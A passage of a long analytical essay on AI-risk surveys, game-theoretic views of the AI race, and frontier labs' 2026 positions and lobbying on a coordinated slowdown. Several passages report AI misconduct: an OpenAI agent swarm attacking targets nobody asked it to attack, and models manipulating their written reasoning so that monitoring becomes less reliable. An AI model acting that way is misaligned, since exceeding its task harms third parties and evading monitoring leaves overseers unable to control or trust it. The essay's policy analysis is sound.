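Of the 675 respondents, 34.7% favored slower progress and 38.4% favored faster progress. The margin of error on the gap is about six points, so neither group was clearly larger.

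The instruction removes rivalry from the question, so a researcher who wanted a slowdown but feared that competitors would take advantage of it could safely choose "slower". Nearly two-thirds of respondents still did not. AI researchers in 2023 therefore disagreed about the right pace, and fear of losing a race was not the only reason.

Disagreement about risk does not fully explain these answers. In the same survey, about 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. Since 65% did not want slower progress, at least 23% must have held both views, give or take a few points of sampling error. They may have thought that delay would sacrifice too much or achieve too little, but the survey had no question about their reasons. Respondents agreed more about safety research, with 70% saying that society should give it higher priority.

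These figures are dated, because respondents answered when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, long before Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing most of the company's code. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote in its *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon".

### Objections to the wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.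 Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how AI would cause it.

Grace's replies mainly address a different criticism, that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

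This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure. But Dietterich's complaint was about the questions, and their wording can greatly change the answers. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) cited a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The 5% figure therefore shows that many researchers took the danger seriously, but it is a poor measure of how large they thought it was. The question about pace is less open to Dietterich's objection because it mentions neither extinction nor superhuman machines.

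### A top worry is not a probability

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%.

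Adding the answers about advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears would bring the total to at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. The answers support Karanam's conclusion that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

These results do not show that researchers think such scenarios are unlikely. Suppose a researcher is sure that AI will spread misinformation and also sees a 10% chance that it will destroy humanity. She might well name misinformation as her main worry, because it is already happening. The team would then record no concern about extinction, although her estimate is twice the median in the AI Impacts survey. Similarly, 86% of respondents to that survey considered misinformation a substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario, and the median respondent also saw a 5% chance of extinction or something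 similar.

A person's main worry is also a poor guide to what pace they want. Someone who fears for people's jobs may want a slowdown as much as someone who fears extinction. Only 1.6% of the London answers were about the speed of development, while 1.0% expressed the opposite fear, that progress might stall.

The response rate was about 4%, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts made this comparison to defend its own survey, but a low response rate does allow for a larger difference between the people who answered and those who didn't.

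### How much depends on who answers

Grace and colleagues compared their results with a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

Estimates are far higher in groups that people join because they are worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered a slightly reworded AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety asked attendees for the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median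 was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%.

The next table applies the worked model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* to each median, using the same payoffs as before. With those payoffs, the game is a deadlock below about 2.7% and a stag hunt above 10%.

| Group | Date | Median estimate | Game for developers who shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 0.38% | Deadlock |
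| AI experts in the same study | 2022 | 3% | Prisoner's dilemma, barely |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 5% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | 25% | Stag hunt |
| Harvard audience | 2025–26 | About 50% | Stag hunt |

The survey estimates match the model only roughly, because the model's payoffs are illustrative and its p is the risk if someone builds superintelligence, whereas the estimates also allow for the possibility that nobody does. But informed people clearly disagree enough about the risk to change the diagnosis. If lab leaders and officials are as divided as these groups, some of them want an agreement and others see nothing to gain from one.

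The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from 20 April to 11 May, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. These figures do not measure what pace the experts prefer, because someone who expects a good outcome may still want to reach it more slowly.

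The panel also shows that such answers can quickly go out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete, in the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

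Even a careful survey can be misreported. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out that the experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that events matched the rapid scenario. An expert could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its report.

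### Why the experts disagree

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But they disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

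In these interviews, the people building the systems were more inclined to believe in the process that many consider most dangerous, which complicates the idea that people who join labs are simply less worried. They may know more about what unreleased models can do, or they may have joined because they already expected AI to become extremely powerful. A sample of 25 people is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

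The 2025 survey of experts mentioned earlier suggested another possible cause of disagreement, which is lack of familiarity with safety research. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI's risks seemed to give higher estimates. Learning about the arguments may have made them more worried, or they may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, since even respondents who had hardly considered the risks gave a median estimate of 5%.

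In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others and gave higher median estimates of extinction risk. Seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

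More evidence about AI's abilities might not settle these disagreements. METR (2025) noted that researchers still disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply, so it can help to ask them in advance how particular test results would change their forecasts.

### National security professionals

Government decisions depend more on officials than on AI researchers. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists for *AI and the Future of National Security* between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

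The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey that asked respondents to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning at least 10 million deaths, and to give the highest chance they would accept for the sake of US leadership in AI. Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate equal to or above their own limit. If this group was typical of all respondents, at least a fifth of it put the risk below 5% but still at or above their limit.

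This result is better evidence of respondents' wishes than a risk estimate alone, because they had to weigh the danger against something they valued. But it does not show that 61% would slow down. An official who expected China to keep developing AI could consider the risk unacceptable and still choose to race, like the worried developer in the earlier example.

These specialists do not set policy either. In the report's foreword, retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, wrote that respondents already leaned towards caution in balancing speed and safety. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy took the opposite position, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

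The institute presented another result less carefully. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%, but the press release said that 33% of respondents expected this. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that it would happen, although at least half of them put the chance at 33% or lower. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which Tkeshelashvili expected would have influenced the answers, so respondents' views may have changed since.

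### What the American public wants

The American public is less divided about the pace of AI development than AI researchers were in 2023. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. Because the researchers answered a different question three years earlier, the contrast does not show that expertise makes people less cautious.

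*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten poll respondents considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China. This suggests that many would accept some loss of competitiveness to keep AI under control, although they did not have to choose between the two in the poll.

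Public support depends on the measure proposed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised a September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% of respondents, including 63% of Republicans, supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

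Because the bill combines a pause with a ban, a voter who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Some supporters may have been willing to slow down even if China didn't, while others may not have thought about China. It would help separate the two groups to tell supporters that China would continue and then ask them again.

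### The missing question

None of these results shows what people would choose for their own company or country if every serious rival verifiably slowed down too. The 2023 question about pace comes closest, but respondents said which global pace would be best for humanity, not whether they would accept limits on themselves, and the answer "somewhat slower" is vague. The July 2026 letter from lab employees does not show this either, because its signers were a self-selected share of staff and asked only for the means to slow down.

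A better question would describe a specific agreement:

> Suppose every company and government able to train frontier AI agreed to stop training more capable models for one year. Inspectors could detect any breach within a month, and a breach by anyone would end the agreement for everyone. Would you want your own organisation to join?

Asking respondents two further questions would identify which game their organisations are playing. The first is whether they would want their organisation to stop for a year even if its rivals carried on. The second is whether they would want it to break the agreement if no one would notice and the others kept to it.

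| Join the agreement? | Stop alone? | Break it secretly? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not applicable | Deadlock |
| Yes | No | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Yes | No | No | Stag hunt |
| Yes | Yes | No | Neither explanation, since this person would slow down anyway |

Respondents should also guess how many of their rivals' leaders would agree to join. If most leaders said yes but expected most others to say no, they would be racing partly because they misjudged each other. Those who refused should say whether they doubted the danger, the value of a delay or the inspections. Someone who rejects the agreement only because they doubt the inspections would work has not really answered the question.

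Surveys should also vary the length of the pause. Researchers could ask randomly chosen groups about one length each: three months, one year, ten years or a ban with no set end. If Shulman is right about lab leaders, support would drop sharply somewhere in that range, and researchers would miss the drop if they asked only a single question about "slowing down".

People may not answer honestly if their employer could learn what they said. One remedy is to show half the staff four unrelated statements and the other half the same four plus "I would support a joint one-year pause". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about half the staff support the pause, though nobody has revealed their own view. The method needs many participants. With 600, the estimate could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction.

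A survey would not work for the executives, major investors and senior officials who decide whether to slow AI development, because there are too few of them. Private interviews would be more useful, but their results would have to be interpreted differently from those of an ordinary poll, since one refusal can be enough to keep a race going. If the leaders of six labs each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to slow down, the chance that all six would agree would be only about 26%.

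## What AI companies say they would do if rivals slowed too

The people who decide how fast frontier AI develops are too few to survey, but in 2026 several of them published their views on slowing it, as did more than a thousand of their employees. Hardly any said directly whether they would slow down if every serious rival verifiably did the same. Their statements still give some idea of whether they want to slow now, would slow if others did, or want only the option of slowing later.

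### The employees' letter

In *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), employees of the leading labs wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better but that nothing guaranteed this. They said their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that society might therefore need the option to buy time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But they said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to deliberately slow all frontier AI development.

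The letter's signatories asked only that Washington back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or specify how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone should. Some news coverage missed this, including ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which presented the letter as a call to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and found that "they don't want a pause".

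The letter describes a collective action problem that would arise if a slowdown became necessary. Someone could sign it while believing that a slowdown is already overdue, or that one will never be necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Jason Wolfe also wanted the capacity for international coordination, but added that "maybe we never need to use it".

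The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch and 1,224 a day later. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed. So did Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Altman and Hassabis do not appear among the leading signatories on the letter's website. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI wrote only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the only lab conspicuously missing was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX.

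On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies and compared them with the number of staff each had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are minimum estimates of how many employees agreed with the letter, because some who agreed may not have seen it or may not have wanted to sign publicly. Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's. Anthropic's employees may be more worried, but signing was also easier for them because their chief executive had signed. A signature from a Meta employee is stronger evidence of agreement, since Meta's chief executive was attacking rival labs for their pessimism that same day. Thezvi also noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people at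 these companies signed.

Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban, called the letter progress but thought its wording hid how much danger experts see. In his view, its opening understated their disagreement over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He also suspected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories meant future systems that could replicate themselves and wipe out humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because a call for the option to "stop" would have driven many signatories away.

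Soares's criticism also affects what the letter can show about the cause of the race. In the worked model, a developer who puts the risk at 2% would refuse a joint ban and one who puts it at 20% would welcome it, yet both could honestly sign. The vague wording attracted more signatures, but it made each one weaker evidence of how large the signer thinks the risk is.

### Slowing later

Anthropic had already said in June that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that one company could not achieve it alone. By then, according to Anthropic, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021 to 2025 average. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that the company wanted labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. It did not ask for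 an immediate halt. Williams (2026), in *AI is learning to build itself*, explained that the proposal would allow the main developers to slow down or temporarily stop if the risks became too hard to control.

Anthropic was therefore willing to slow down only later, and only if its rivals did too. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint is hardest to sustain when AGI is close, so rivals may be least willing to join in at the time Anthropic has chosen.

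OpenAI took a similar position that month in a post asking for the ability to slow frontier development if needed. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* attributed the post to Altman and Pachocki. OpenAI's *Our principles* goes a little further and in effect forecasts that joint pauses will sometimes be necessary. The company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

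OpenAI may still refuse some kinds of joint slowdown. Its *Built for broad benefit* argues that the future is safer if power is widely distributed than if a few companies or governments hold it. A company with that view could reject an agreement that let only a few approved labs work at the frontier, even if it wanted slower development.

### Slowing now

By September, senior people at both companies were calling for slower development. Pachocki wrote that the situation called for "extreme caution" and that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also thought broader interventions were necessary, including international coordination. He was therefore willing for OpenAI to stop scaling alone in some circumstances, but "as needed" leaves OpenAI to decide when.

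In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

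He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need different amounts of cooperation:

- Each lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
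- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible.

The step Anthropic took alone makes it easier for others to check on the company, but does not slow development. The limits on speed depend on other labs, but some do not depend on China. This makes Amodei's condition easier to meet than the one Anthropic set in June, which called for agreement among labs in several countries. A milder slowdown needs fewer participants, and Amodei thought a coordinated one would not give up the American lead.

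His essay also helps to explain why the 2023 pause letter failed. Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have made good use of the time. He compared studying the safety of such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more useful to study, and that an extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk. This is close to what Bostrom recommended and what Shulman expected lab leaders to want. Lack of coordination was therefore not the only obstacle in 2023, because at least one important leader did not think a pause was worth having.

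In late November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it is possible to build it safely. A pause that every country verifiably joined would remove his worry about authoritarian states, but his other two arguments would still apply. His position on a general pause therefore looks mostly like disagreement about whether it is worthwhile, while his position on a slower pace looks like a collective action problem. He added that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, it would stop.

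In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Amodei "has to take this position", because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful and responsible company leads others to copy its safety practices. He admitted that this works best for the company in front and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is still "woefully inadequate".

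### Stopping at a shared limit

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they were not asking for a slowdown now. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reported that they wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

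Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They did not make it conditional on what rivals do, so taken literally it is a promise to stop even if OpenAI is the only lab that does. But it applies only if OpenAI recognises that its next system would escape human control, and labs may disagree about that or find out too late. The proposed limits would apply earlier, but Altman and Brockman want all the labs to share them.

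Altman and Brockman may not agree on when to stop. Twelve days earlier, Altman had told the New York Times that he and Brockman considered it a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Hassabis wants a body to review models before release, according to The Next Web. That could delay a dangerous product, but would not necessarily slow training or stop a lab from using a new model internally. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who signed the July letter, named him among the leaders who have publicly supported having the ability to slow down. His position is closer to wanting that ability than to wanting a slowdown now.

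Musk's view is less clear. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but this does not show which steps of its three-step plan Musk would accept for xAI. No prominent xAI employees signed the July letter, but that does not settle the question either, since they may have disagreed with the letter, worried about their jobs or never been invited to sign.

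At Meta, Zhao wrote beside his signature that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research who also signed, warned that AI agents could now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. But days before the letter, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in promoting openly available models as the way to make AI safe. Zuckerberg objected to the letter's cause because he opposes tight control of AI as such, not because rivals might cheat. A verified joint slowdown would require a good deal of control, so his remarks suggest that he would refuse one, as would some founders of smaller companies, such as LeCun and Barnett.

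| Speaker | Slow now? | Slow if rivals do? | Slow alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Not requested | Want the option | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June | No | Yes, once the danger has grown | No |
| Pachocki | Soon | Yes | "As needed" |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes to a slower pace, no to a pause | Only if safe AI seemed impossible, apart from small steps |
| Altman and Brockman | No | Yes, at agreed limits | Rather than lose human control |
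| Hassabis | Not stated | Wants the option | Not stated |
| Musk | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zuckerberg | No | Probably not | No |

The small steps in Amodei's row include delaying one training run by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). None of these leaders has offered to join a pause that starts today, but most of those who have given a view accept some form of joint restraint, either later or in a mild form.

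### Whether the statements are self-serving

Some critics regard such warnings as advertising, because calling a technology dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei on AI's dangers "also reads as a positioning statement". Karpf pointed out that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market.

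Advertising explains boasts about power better than it explains admissions of weakness. OpenAI's main safety tool is monitoring the reasoning its models write before they answer. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), Pachocki conceded that this monitoring was becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had also had incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe. Such admissions might impress an investor looking for signs of rapid progress, but they would worry a bank considering giving AI agents access to its systems.

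Others suspect the large labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Permanent outside evaluators and regular audits would be a heavier burden for a small lab than for Anthropic. But Amodei's second essay contains proposals that would not protect his company. He wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas, and he does not want compliance with an AI law to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect itself would more likely ask for a single weak law and immunity from liability. Anthropic's lobbyists may ask for less than Amodei does in his essay.

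Self-interest also doesn't distinguish honest proposals for a slowdown from dishonest ones, because a company in any position in the race could have a selfish reason to propose one. A leading company benefits from a slowdown that preserves its lead, while a company that has fallen behind benefits from one that holds back the leader. Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI, yet senior people at both companies called for restraint in the same month.

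A company's preference for a joint slowdown can be real even if its motive is selfish. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care only about profit can still do better by slowing down together. A lab that wanted a joint slowdown only to protect its business would face a collective action problem just as much as one that wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Its motive would matter more in negotiations, because it would press for limits that hurt its rivals more than itself.

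### How much a company risks by saying yes

A more serious problem is that a company can benefit when its rivals slow down even if it has no plan to slow down itself. In the worked model, if its rival holds back, a developer that will build anyway gains 0.74 when the risk is 1%, 0.71 when it is 5% and 0.60 when it is 20%. Developers therefore have a reason to argue for caution whether they are in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

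An insincere offer to stop together is riskier, because somebody might accept it, but the risk is small while an agreement looks unlikely. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would lose 0.16 if a ban replaced the race. If it gave its offer a one-in-twenty chance of leading to a ban, its expected loss from making the offer would be only 0.008, which favourable publicity could easily outweigh. The same offer would be much better evidence of sincerity if governments were close to an agreement, or if the company had named a limit that would soon apply to it.

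Individual employees usually have less to gain from such publicity than their companies do, although many own shares. Marketing is a less plausible motive for the Meta staff who publicly took a position contrary to their chief executive's, and for Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic. Coxon's resignation is evidence of his own fears, but not of what Anthropic would agree to.

Public statements also let other people hold a company to its word. In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published two months after Amodei first called for a slower pace, outside critics attacked his company for continuing to race. If the United States and China agreed on a verifiable speed limit, Amodei would be embarrassed to oppose it. The employees' letter may put less pressure on the companies, because it is addressed to the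 government. One reader of thezvi's post argued that such letters work best against management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, and doubted that this one would change American policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that they know they lack expertise and that public signals like this make it politically safer for them to act.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. After the essays of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to think each other unconcerned about AI risk, even if they doubt each other's promises. But Zuckerberg's remarks give both companies reason to expect that at least one well-funded competitor would continue if they slowed down.

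## Whether the companies' conduct matches their statements

Barnett judges whether labs want collective restraint by whether they lobby for it, and in 2025 he knew of none that did. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments for some kind of shared restraint, but both had also tried to weaken rules that could have supported it.

### What the labs asked legislators for

According to Axios, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill in late July 2026 that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. In September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to advocate international standards for when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, two of which would set requirements for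 the outside bodies that assess or audit AI. OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI's capabilities. None of the bills would directly slow AI development, but reliable auditors would make it easier to check whether companies were complying with a joint slowdown.

OpenAI was less helpful in Massachusetts, where legislators were considering a rule that large developers must hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the rule while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays reporting by The Information. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) dates OpenAI's letters of objection to 18 and 19 August. On 18 August,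 OpenAI also announced that it had paused some of its training for safety reasons, even as it was asking for less frequent outside checks.

OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which requires annual audits. Lehane later listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures the company had supported. These positions are compatible because the texts differed. For example, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* requires an annual audit and a risk report updated at least every 180 days.

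Whether a joint slowdown lasts could depend on how often the firms are checked. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a 6% yearly risk of disaster, two firms can keep pacing themselves only if each learns of the other's progress within 10.5 months. Annual audits would be slightly too infrequent, but evaluations every four months would be frequent enough if rivals learned the results.

Google objected that nobody had yet set standards for such tests. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), similarly told Massachusetts legislators that mandatory audits were premature until the state knew whether credible auditors existed and what standards they would apply. A company that sincerely holds this view should support bills that create the standards, as OpenAI did in California.

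A lab that wants a joint slowdown has a reason to accept frequent audits, because they would reveal what its rivals are doing. A lab in deadlock would see them mainly as a burden. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts rule is therefore some evidence that it wants joint restraint. OpenAI's opposition is weaker evidence of the opposite, since it might prefer one federal system. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) had argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws. A lab worried about being the only one to slow down would make that argument, but so would one that wanted no rules.

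OpenAI's leaders have also been involved in election campaigns. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that Brockman was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes industry-friendly AI policy, and that Lehane was considered a force behind it. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. By September Lehane was naming the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. Goldman's article appeared in April, before the Hugging Face break-in, so it is evidence only of what Brockman was willing to fund before that summer. Whether he has kept funding the committee since then would be better evidence of what he wants now.

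The companies have the money to lobby for a slowdown. A group of technology companies that included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent $50 million on federal lobbying between January and September 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. That total covers every subject, so it does not show how much they spent resisting AI rules. OpenAI's support for the bill, which would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, is more informative. The threat of such lawsuits would make every developer more careful, including OpenAI's rivals, so a lab that wanted the whole field to slow down would have a reason to keep that threat in place.

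### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had the better record on state laws until 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

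Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that no provision required it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. However, Hashim found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

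A speed limit works only if someone can stop a lab that exceeds it, and can do so well before a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic's draft bill would have made this harder. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to have become policy language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company does not open negotiations with its ideal law, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would start with this one.

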